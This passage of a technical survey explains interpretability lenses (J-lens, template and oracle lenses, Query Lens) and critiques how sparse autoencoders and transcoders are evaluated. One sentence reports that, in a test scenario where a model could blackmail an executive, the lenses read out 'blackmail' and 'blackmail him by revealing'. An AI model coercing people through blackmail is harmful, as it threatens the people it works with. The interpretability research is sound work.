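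Gurnee and colleagues also use these vectors as a dictionary to define the J-space, the set of activations that can be written as a sum of at most *k* J-lens vectors, each with a weight of zero or more. If *k* = 1 in the Mars example, the J-space is the positive halves of the two axes. The closest point in it to (0.5,2) is (0,2), which is the activation's J-space component, and (0.5,0) is left over. With *k* = 2, every activation with no negative coordinates would be in the J-space. A real vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has coordinates, so without a limit on *k*, the J-space could include nearly any activation. Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace, because adding two of its members can produce a vector that needs more than *k* terms.

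In practice *k* is usually 25 or less. According to *J-Space*, this figure came from adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction by less than a random direction would. The median number of vectors in the middle layers was about 25.

The resulting sum looks like an SAE reconstruction, but its dictionary comes from the model's vocabulary and isn't trained to reconstruct activations. It reconstructs them poorly, since the J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this small component is unusually important for what the model can report and reason with. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, a shared store that many brain processes can read.

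Using the same vectors both to read an activation and to rebuild it can introduce concepts that the activation doesn't contain. The network described earlier adds (1,0) for cat and (1,1) for happy, so the vectors that read the two concepts perfectly are (1,−1) and (0,1). An activation of (1,0) contains only cat, but as a sum of reading vectors it is (1,−1) + (0,1), or one part cat and one part happy. Interference can be milder in a space with thousands of dimensions, but a word's appearance in the sum still doesn't prove that the model represents the concept.

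### Concepts longer than one token

All three lenses can return only single tokens. "Photosynthesis" is several tokens in Claude's vocabulary, so the J-lens shows "phot" at best, and "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries that the reader has to put together. A ranked list also doesn't show how concepts relate, so the reader can't tell whether "spider", "legs" and "eight" belong to one thought or to three.

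Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions. The **template lens** starts from a chosen list of about 12,700 common words. For each word *w*, Claude writes short passages that lead up to *w* and stop just before it. The researchers run the model on them and average the activations at the last position, which gives a vector μ*w*. The template is

(Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹(μ*w* − μ)

where μ is the overall average, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how their coordinates vary together, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The second factor is a difference in means. The first tilts it away from directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons, much as logistic regression does. So a template is really a linear probe for "the model is about to say *w*".

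This formula would give the average derivative that the J-lens estimates if activations followed a Gaussian distribution and the probability of saying *w* depended only on the activation, but neither condition holds exactly. Like the tuned lens, the template lens tends to skip to the answer. Some words also rank highly on many unrelated transcripts, so Gurnee and colleagues filter them out. The template lens needs a few hundred runs of the model per word. Its word list can include phrases. An open version for Qwen3.6-27B, in the collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, has more than 13,000 entries, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand".

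The **oracle lens** generates phrases instead of choosing them from a list. Gurnee and colleagues train one language model, the reconstructor, to convert any phrase into a template vector. They then freeze it and use reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases for a given activation. The oracle's reward is higher when a weighted sum of the phrases' vectors is closer to the activation. In a test scenario where the model could blackmail an executive, the J-lens gave "black", the template lens gave "blackmail", and an oracle lens for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave phrases including "blackmail him by revealing".

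The oracle lens is a step towards natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in prose and have their own section below. In those, the reconstructor keeps training alongside the describing model, so the two can come to rely on details that aren't in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that freezing the reconstructor makes such invented details less likely, but it also makes the reconstruction much less accurate. The oracle lens takes by far the most compute of the lenses because it requires training two extra models.

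### What a J-lens costs

Gurnee and colleagues' default lens uses 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, far less text than the billion tokens that Bussmann and colleagues used for each SAE. The difference in computation is smaller. *Anthropic's J-lens*, a research engineer's account of the method, explains that computing the Jacobian takes one backward pass through the model for each coordinate of the late residual stream. For a model with 5,120 coordinates, 1,000 prompts therefore require 5.12 million backward passes, which cover 655 million tokens. However, one set of passes serves every layer, whereas each layer needs its own SAE.

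Far fewer prompts will do. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the lens needed only 10 prompts to beat both older lenses, and more prompts improved it only modestly. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, also found that 10 prompts seemed to work well. Using 10 cuts the total to about 6.6 million tokens. The open collection's developers used 25 prompts for each of eight models. They also offer a variant with a modified backward pass, which they say gives cleaner readings in early layers.

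Once *J* has been fitted, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication per layer before the unembedding. Many users can skip the fitting, because Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Welcome to the J-Space* that ready-made lenses for 36 open models are on Neuronpedia, a website that also hosts SAE labels.

### Reading an SAE latent through a lens

A lens accepts any vector in the residual stream, including the direction of an SAE latent. Multiplying the direction by *U* gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the latent promotes. The latent's strength scales all the scores equally, so their order is the same in every context and one list of tokens describes the latent. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also multiplies the direction by the next attention layer's weights to see how that layer would respond to it.

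For many latents, especially in early layers, the list of tokens is gibberish. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, put this down partly to the paths the logit lens leaves out. Suppose two components come after the latent, with Jacobians *K*₁ and *K*₂. Each adds its output to the stream, so their combined effect on a small change is

(*I* + *K*₂)(*I* + *K*₁) = *I* + *K*₁ + *K*₂ + *K*₂*K*₁

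The term *I* is the direct path, on which the latent's direction reaches the output unchanged. The other terms are indirect paths that go through the first component, the second, or both in turn. The logit lens keeps only *I*. Query Lens multiplies the latent's direction by the whole product before applying *U*. Its formula takes the derivatives at a reference input, whereas the J-lens averages them over a corpus.

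Query Lens can also work backwards from a latent to the input words that activate it. It carries the latent's encoder row back through the earlier layers to the input and ranks tokens by how much substituting each one would raise the latent's raw score. The decoder direction instead gives words that the latent promotes. For one latent in layer 1, the logit lens gave fragments such as "anwhile" and "theless", while Query Lens gave "Everest", "summit", "GoPro" and "film", which suggest something like travel documentaries. The main experiments used four models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so it's unclear how well Query Lens works on large models.

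### Sparse features inside the unembedding

One can also use an SAE to explain a lens's scores. The token "bug" has a single row in the unembedding, whether it means an insect or a software fault, so a high score for "bug" doesn't show which meaning it reflects. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE on the rows of the unembedding instead of on activations. The SAE writes each row as the sum of a shared average, a few weighted feature directions and a small error. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the vector that the lens passes to the unembedding, so the score splits into a contribution from each of these parts.

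Suppose the row for "bug" is twice a software-fault direction plus once an insect direction, and the vector's dot products with those directions are 3 and 0.5. "Bug" then scores 6 + 0.5 = 6.5, nearly all of it from software faults. In a real case, He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-2B the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The features contributed 20.43 to this difference and the error contributed −0.06. The features that contributed most were related to software defects.

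The features don't account for every score this accurately. Across six models, they gave a score difference with the right sign and less than 50% error in 72% to 81% of cases. When He and colleagues replaced the whole unembedding of one Gemma model with its reconstruction, the top token stayed the same only 33% of the time.

The method is useful for checking how a lens's readings depend on the text used to fit it. He et al. fitted J-lenses to Ministral-3-8B on English and on Chinese text and applied them to the same activations. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while lenses fitted on different samples of the same language did so for at most 10% of prompts. English words in a J-lens reading are therefore poor evidence that the model is working in English. The underlying concept is often more stable than the word. With English and German lenses on Qwen3.5-9B,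 the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens for 81% of prompts at one layer.

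## Which lens finds the concepts a model is computing with?

A model asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has must work out that the animal is a spider, although "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Prompts like this are good tests of a lens because the researcher knows which concept the lens should show. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) uses six sets of such prompts to compare its J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens.

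### Six tests with a known intermediate

The sets cover multi-hop questions, order of operations in arithmetic, multilingual prompts, poetry, typos and associations. Each intermediate is a single token that does not appear in the prompt and is not the model's next word. The researchers choose one position in each prompt and apply the lens there at every layer. A lens recovers an intermediate at *k* if it ranks that token in its top *k* at any layer, and pass@*k* is the fraction of intermediates it recovers.

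If the best ranks of three intermediates are 1, 4 and 30, then pass@1 is 1/3, pass@5 is 2/3 and pass@50 is 1. Gurnee and colleagues plot pass@*k* against log *k* and take the area under the curve, so that the score doesn't depend on one choice of *k*. They scale the area so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-hop questions and associations but large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token reveals little about the concepts the model is using.

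These scores barely measure false alarms, because they don't penalise a lens for ranking irrelevant words highly as long as the right one also appears. Counting a success at any layer also favours the logit lens. Neel Nanda suggests in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that intermediates often remain in the activation until late layers, where the logit lens works well. If so, the J-lens's ability to show them earlier would hardly affect the score, though it could matter to someone trying to follow the computation.

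Nanda also points out that most of the J-lens's lead comes from including later positions. When the derivatives cover only the current position, the lens does only slightly better than the logit lens on these tests. Later positions matter because a model that has just read "Michael Jordan", for example, looks up facts such as "basketball" that it may use only later, if at all.

### Removing and swapping concepts

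A lens can show a word even when the model isn't using the direction that the lens assigns to it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore removed each lens's direction for the intermediate from the activations and measured how much the output probabilities changed. On multi-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the probabilities about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. This test somewhat favours the J-lens, which is built from derivatives of the output and so tends to pick directions the output is sensitive to.

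A coordinate swap is more demanding, because it has to produce a particular new answer. Let *V* be a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for the original concept and its replacement. The swap finds how much of each vector the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest alone:

*c* = *V*⁺*h*

*h*′ = *h* + *V*(swap(*c*) − *c*)

Here *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*, which gives the two amounts correctly even when the vectors aren't perpendicular. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1,0,0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6,0.8,0) and the activation is (3.6,0.8,5). The activation contains 3 parts spider and 1 part ant, plus a remainder of (0,0,5). Swapping the amounts gives (2.8,2.4,5). Plain dot products would give 3.6 and 2.8 instead of 3 and 1, because each vector points partly along the other.

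Replacing "spider" with "ant" in Sonnet 4.5's activations on the web-spinning question changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, swaps along J-lens vectors put the new answer first 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along the other lenses' vectors worked substantially less often on all three models.

The "ant" vector might contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly, without the model using the concept of an ant. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

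Other swaps are harder to explain as just inserting an answer. When the first line of a couplet ended in "night", Sonnet 4.5 ended the second with "the coming fight". The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the intervention also changed the word before the rhyme.

If a lens vector stands for a concept, swapping it for another should work whatever the question. Exchanging France for China, for example, should change the capital, the language and the continent. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with countries, months, animals and number words, asking four questions about each. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. The swap failed more often when the original concept's vector was only weakly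 present beforehand. Number words may have done worst because the model does the calculation elsewhere, or because it represents small integers along directions that don't match the vectors for their tokens.

### Where each lens goes wrong

The ranking reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is the best of the three at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens is the worst, and through most of the network its probabilities are further from the model's final ones than the logit lens's are. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a lens that shows the output early has less room to show the steps leading to it. That's reasonable for studying intermediate steps, but the tuned lens is the better choice for finding out when a model's next-token prediction settles.

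Their examples show that the errors depend on depth, measured as a percentage of the way through the network. On a prompt where the model has to identify Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% onwards, and in some layers it ranks "Mars" below predictions of the output.

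| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Noise | Mostly a fixed guess that ignores the activation | Noise |
| About 38–58% | Mostly fragments | The eventual output | Intermediates begin to appear |
| About 62–92% | Many intermediates | The eventual output | Intermediates |
| Last few layers | The next token | The next token | The next token |

The difference between the J-lens and the logit lens matters most in the second band. Their vectors for the same token become fairly similar there (average cosine similarity rises from near zero to about 0.7), but the lenses still rarely agree on the top token. On a string of amino acids from a fluorescent protein, the J-lens gave a coherent series of intermediates, while the logit lens gave mostly noise throughout. In the third band, the logit lens captures much of the same content as the J-lens, and Gurnee and colleagues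 call it very useful in practice. They say the tuned lens has not given them useful signal beyond the other two.

The J-lens also has errors that the table doesn't show. At some positions in the middle layers, its top words make no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether these words are noise from the averaging, pieces of concepts with no single-token name, or real content they fail to recognise. They also haven't measured how often this happens.

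### The replication on Qwen

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated the comparison on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens fitted on 25 prompts. They wrote new test sets to suit the model's abilities and compared the J-lens vector for each English intermediate with the logit-lens vector for the same word and the J-lens vectors for its Chinese translation and for the answer. They scored readings by the harmonic mean of the intermediate's rank, which gives most weight to prompts where the word ranks near the top. They scored swaps by the change in the probability of the new correct answer.

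The multilingual result replicated for both readings and swaps. Nanda also counts the typo and association results as successes, although the association scores were poor. Each association prompt had only one accepted answer, which made the test very hard, and when he inspected examples by hand, relevant words ranked much higher than others. This is weaker evidence, since he made the judgement after seeing the scores. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which he says could be due to experimenter error or the weaker model.

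The multi-hop result is the hardest to interpret. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer consistently worked better. For example, a model might be asked to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction, replacing France with China also moves the activation from Paris towards Beijing. The swap could then change the answer even if the model never identified France as a separate step.

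Nanda thinks the Qwen questions were too easy and relied on pairs like this one. He finds the timing evidence from Claude convincing, because a shared "Frenchness" direction would make both swaps about equally effective at the same depth. But his team's experiment can't confirm that on Qwen, so the evidence for two separate steps still comes mainly from Anthropic's results on its own models.

He also expects swaps to be less reliable than readings. A J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, so removing it leaves part of the concept behind. Making the swap stronger to compensate also amplifies the error in the vector.

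### What the average derivative can recover

The J-lens uses one average matrix in place of many different derivatives. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with an invertible covariance matrix, this average derivative equals the slope of the linear fit with the smallest squared error. The fit predicts the average final activation, over the current and later positions, from the activation under study.

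The function *x*³ has the derivative 3*x*². If *x* is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. The two can differ when *x* is not Gaussian. For example, if *x* is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 because *x*³ equals *x* at both points.

In the Gaussian case, the J-lens would therefore be a kind of regression, although its developers value it for not being one. It would still differ from the tuned lens, which learns to match the output at the current position only. The proof also leaves out the activations at other positions, which affect later states in a real transformer. A regression can pick up the effects of these activations, as it can those of correlated coordinates, while a derivative holds the activations fixed.

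Yan and colleagues use the gap between the two answers to explain why the J-lens fails in early layers. On Qwen3-8B, the errors from the network's nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian activations both shrink in layers closer to the output, which suggests that the early noise comes at least partly from the lens. The model itself may also change where the noise ends, and Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence for this. They mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and measured the resulting activations without using the lens. In early layers, the activations shifted smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, they mostly sat close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

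Averaging also hides which pairs of positions matter. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the derivative for each pair and found that a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its near neighbours. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. When the researchers rebuilt the lens from only the largest 20% of pairs, an intermediate ranked in the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, up from 18.7. Keeping only the largest 1% lowered the average to 16.5. With the 20% version, the average rose from 40.1 to 48.4 on multilingual prompts but fell slightly on multi-hop questions. The researchers call the work unfinished, and the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model.

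Those results also cast some doubt on the idea that the J-lens works because it includes effects on later positions. A lens built only from each position's effect on itself scored 17.1, not far below the full lens, while one built only from effects on later positions scored 15.0. This score is higher when a word appears in many places, whereas pass@*k* needs it to appear only once, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other.

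Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the Gaussian assumption because transformer activations have extreme outliers. They ask instead which directions survive the averaging. If *v* is a direction of length 1, then

‖*Jv*‖ = *a* × *ρ*τ × *ρ*c

The first factor, *a*, is the average size of the effect that a small push along *v* has on the final layer. The second, *ρ*τ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the effect points the same way at successive later positions. The third, *ρ*c, is the same measure across contexts.

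Suppose a push changes the final activation by (2,0) at one later position and by (−2,0) at the next. The average size is 2, but the effects cancel, so *ρ*τ is 0 and the lens matrix maps the direction to zero. The same happens if the effect is (2,0) in half of all contexts and (−2,0) in the other half, but then *ρ*c is 0 instead. The J-lens therefore favours concepts whose effects are large, steady from token to token and similar across contexts. It should do worse on grammatical details that change with every word and on features whose meaning depends on an instruction, such as "today is opposite day".

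The formula is an identity that follows from the definitions, so it holds for any network. It doesn't show which concepts in a real language model have these properties. Ostrow and colleagues tested its predictions on small two-layer transformers that tracked three hidden states in an artificial sequence. When they varied how long the states persisted, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every training run. When they varied how fast the states rotated, the order matched in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. When they varied consistency across contexts, the order again matched, but the readings were noisier and the differences between states were smaller than predicted.

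They also prove that a direction the lens selects can account for almost any share of the variance in the activations. Suppose one coordinate is always 10 or −10 and later layers don't use it, while another is always 0.1 or −0.1 and later layers multiply it by 5. The lens keeps only the second, which accounts for about 0.01% of the variance. The J-space can therefore be a small part of an activation and still have a large effect on the output.

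### Lenses for images

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the J-lens to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One lens reads the part that processes image patches, and another reads the language model that combines the patches with the question. Both return words, so a researcher can check whether "bicycle" is readable in one patch, in the image as a whole or just before the answer.

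A plain average over positions works badly here because image tokens usually far outnumber text tokens. For the language model's lens, Huang and Wang give image, text and template tokens equal total weight, and both their lenses measure effects on text positions only. Raw readings of visual activations still tend to show the same uninformative words for every image. Subtracting the average activation over a set of ordinary photographs helps by removing what the images have in common.

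They report that intervening on these concepts can redirect answers to questions that need several reasoning steps. The effect was generally stronger when they used a set of tokens for each concept instead of its name alone. A larger set also changes more of the activation, so a stronger effect isn't necessarily a more precise one. In models they trained, concepts became readable early in training, while the ability to select the concept relevant to a question became reliable later.

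### How much lies outside the J-space

The J-space holds at most 10% of the variance, but variance is a poor measure of what a lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with difference-in-means probes for unspoken intermediate concepts, built without the J-lens. They split each probe into a J-space part, typically 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Across 90 two-hop questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time, so most of its effect had come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

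The result applies to concepts with short names. On another set of multi-hop questions, where the names of the intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, the J-lens read and swapped single-token names well but did much worse on longer ones. The template lens, which has one vector per word or phrase, did about equally well at every length. Swapping its vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not.

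The J-space also holds few separate ideas at once. As Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far ranked in the J-lens's top 25 in at least one middle layer, and only one or two did in any single layer. When the list was 80 related words, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared once the model had read the first few. A word in the lens may therefore reflect the general topic, and isn't good evidence that the model is thinking of that particular item.

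A model can use information that the J-lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue them. The model broke its lines at about the right place, which requires some record of line length, but the J-lens showed no numbers. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

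A concept can also appear in the lens when the model isn't using the representation that the lens reads. "Spanish" appeared at similar rates whether Sonnet 4.5 was naming the language of a Spanish passage or continuing the passage. Swapping the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" made the model name French as the language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

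## Do sparse autoencoders recover the features a network uses?

A lens takes its dictionary from the model's vocabulary, but an SAE has to learn one. Nobody has a list of a language model's real features to check the learned dictionary against, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Much of the dispute over SAEs is about how much researchers can conclude from those scores.

### What the standard scores measure

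Most comparisons use SAEBench, the set of tests by Karvonen and colleagues:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How closely the SAE rebuilds activations and preserves the model's predictions at a given sparsity |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts where a latent is active from its written label |
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier detects a known concept from only one or a few latents |
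| Absorption | How often a general latent stays off because a more specific one contains its direction |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity and leave its other facts alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether zeroing the latents for gender, say, stops a biased classifier from using gender to guess profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether zeroing the latents for one class harms only that class's probe |
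| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but not other knowledge |

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited most of these tests, which he had helped to develop. He trained four SAEs and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents zeroed, the SAEs' scores on SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He advises against using either test. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which did best on three tests of how well an SAE separates concepts, because two of those tests were SCR and TPP.

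The other scores are more usable but noisy. Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction is therefore easy to measure reliably, but an SAE can rebuild an activation perfectly from the wrong latents, as in the "red square" example.

### A test with known features

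Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how often SAEs reconstruct activations well despite learning the wrong latents. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and built each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, to match the data. For each true feature, they found the latent with the most similar direction and counted it as a match if the cosine similarity was above 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

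When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of the 3,200 features. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding only 3. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%.

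The SAEs recovered mainly the most common features, so the 9% result is less bad than it sounds. At the frequencies used in this test, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The SAEs could therefore cover much of a typical activation and still miss nearly all the rare features, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for something unusual.

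The test is also very crowded, with 20 features of strength 1 active in 100 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a dot product of about 0.1 or −0.1, and these overlaps add up to a typical error of about 0.45 in each absent feature's score. By chance, about 40 absent features would then score above 1, which is roughly what a present feature scores. The same arithmetic gives an error of only 0.26 for 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK found nearly all the features in the version with equal frequencies, which was just as crowded.

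In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide more realistic artificial data, with correlated and hierarchical features, and also find that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good latents. When Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on this data, the three weaker ones explained 77–89% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was only 0.31–0.50. The fourth, TopK, had an average similarity of 0.64–0.83, but its advantage may be limited to artificial data, since it did not carry over to their tests on Gemma.

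### Random baselines on a real model

Nobody can count the recovered features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues measured how much worse an SAE does when part of it can't learn. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training. A frozen encoder keeps its random starting rows, so training sets only the thresholds and the decoder. A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

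The table shows averages over three runs of a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B. Random guessing would score 0.5 on the probing tests. The last column comes from the RAVEL benchmark.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
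| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, but this overstates the result because they pick the best baseline separately for each test. The frozen decoder comes closest to trained SAEs on probing but does much worse on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder does about as well as trained SAEs on causal editing but loses more than a third of their above-chance accuracy on five-latent probing. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each design was run only three times, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two designs perform equally well.

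The baselines are also only partly random. The frozen decoder is paired with a trained encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and the probing and interpretability scores depend on when latents are active. The soft-frozen decoder can itself learn, since a latent that starts at (1,0) can move to (0.8,0.6), which has a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at (0,1). Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough for a good score.

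The frozen encoder is a better control for when latents activate, and it scored lower on interpretability. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the average score was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Even so, its single best latent for each concept reached an average probing accuracy of 64%. A test that picks the best of 73,728 latents will find some that correlate with the concept by chance. The experiment shows that good scores on these tests don't prove that an SAE's latents are real features. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a critique of how SAEs are evaluated, not as a verdict against SAEs.

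A search found no published reply to this experiment, but SAE researchers responded to an earlier one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Under automatic labelling, the latents scored about as high for interpretability as those from trained transformers. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so the latents can reflect the text even though the network has learned nothing. A later version, titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings".

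According to a second-hand summary in the online thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several researchers accepted the result but attributed it partly to the labelling method. A comparison of trained and random versions of the model Pythia-1B by Karvonen and colleagues gives this some support. SAEs on the trained version generally scored significantly higher on every test except TPP, though the researchers caution that most of their tests are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model. Other tests therefore appear to distinguish a trained network from a random one, but a good label score alone is still poor evidence that an SAE has recovered the features a network uses.

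### Absorption leaves gaps in general latents

Absorption, which can keep a "starts with S" latent off for the word "short", can occur whenever one concept implies another. If a "pig" latent absorbs the "mammal" direction, someone using the "mammal" latent to find texts about mammals would miss the ones about pigs. The passages that activate the "mammal" latent most strongly would all be about mammals, so reading them would not reveal the gap.

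SAEBench measures absorption with a first-letter task, where the right answer is known. Karvonen and colleagues train a linear probe to detect, for example, words that start with S, and find the latents that best detect the same words. They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but these latents miss. A miss counts as absorption if another active latent points partly along the probe's direction and contributes at least 40% of the probe's score.

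The absorption score can mislead if an SAE has other faults. In the first release of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had little absorption. After the developers improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. The developers believe the earlier SAEs had looked good because so many of their latents were dead.

### Latents that change from one run to the next

If an SAE recovered a network's features, a second SAE with different random starting weights should find the same ones. But *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found substantially different latents in SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds.

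To test whether more data helps, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched their latents one-to-one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a close match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million. More data did not consistently improve SAEBench scores for probing, absorption or interpretability, so two SAEs can do about equally well on the benchmark with few latents in common.

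They also prove that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples will agree once there is enough data, provided that a single dictionary minimizes the loss and training finds it. But that dictionary could still be wrong. If it contains a "red square" latent, every run will learn that latent, even if the network represents red and square separately. So matching the 500-million-token SAE doesn't prove that an SAE matches the network.

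Other work that Ghosh and colleagues cite suggests that the instability matters less than it seems. The latents that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and groups of them span much the same subspace each time. For example, one run might learn the directions (1,0) and (0,1), and another (0.8,0.6) and (−0.6,0.8). Either pair can describe every point in the plane. But a label for any one of these latents describes a direction that depends on the run, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat single latents as the network's own concepts.

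### Transcoder latents that match single neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested how stable latents are across training runs in transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. The number of latents with a close match in a second run rose from 9,800 in a dictionary of 32,000 to 22,000 in a dictionary of a million, but their share fell from about 30% to 2%.

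Many of the stable latents were nearly copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of one MLP neuron. About 90% of neuron features recurred in the second run. Of the other latents, about 9% recurred in the smallest dictionary and about 1% in the largest.

Across 13 public transcoders, neuron features were usually a minority of the dictionary. They still accounted for over half of all latent activations in late layers, because they were active more than ten times as often as other latents. In the late layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, they made up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of activations. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

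This partly supports transcoders, because the network does use its neurons. But it also makes it less clear what the transcoder adds. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained a small linear correction to their output. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

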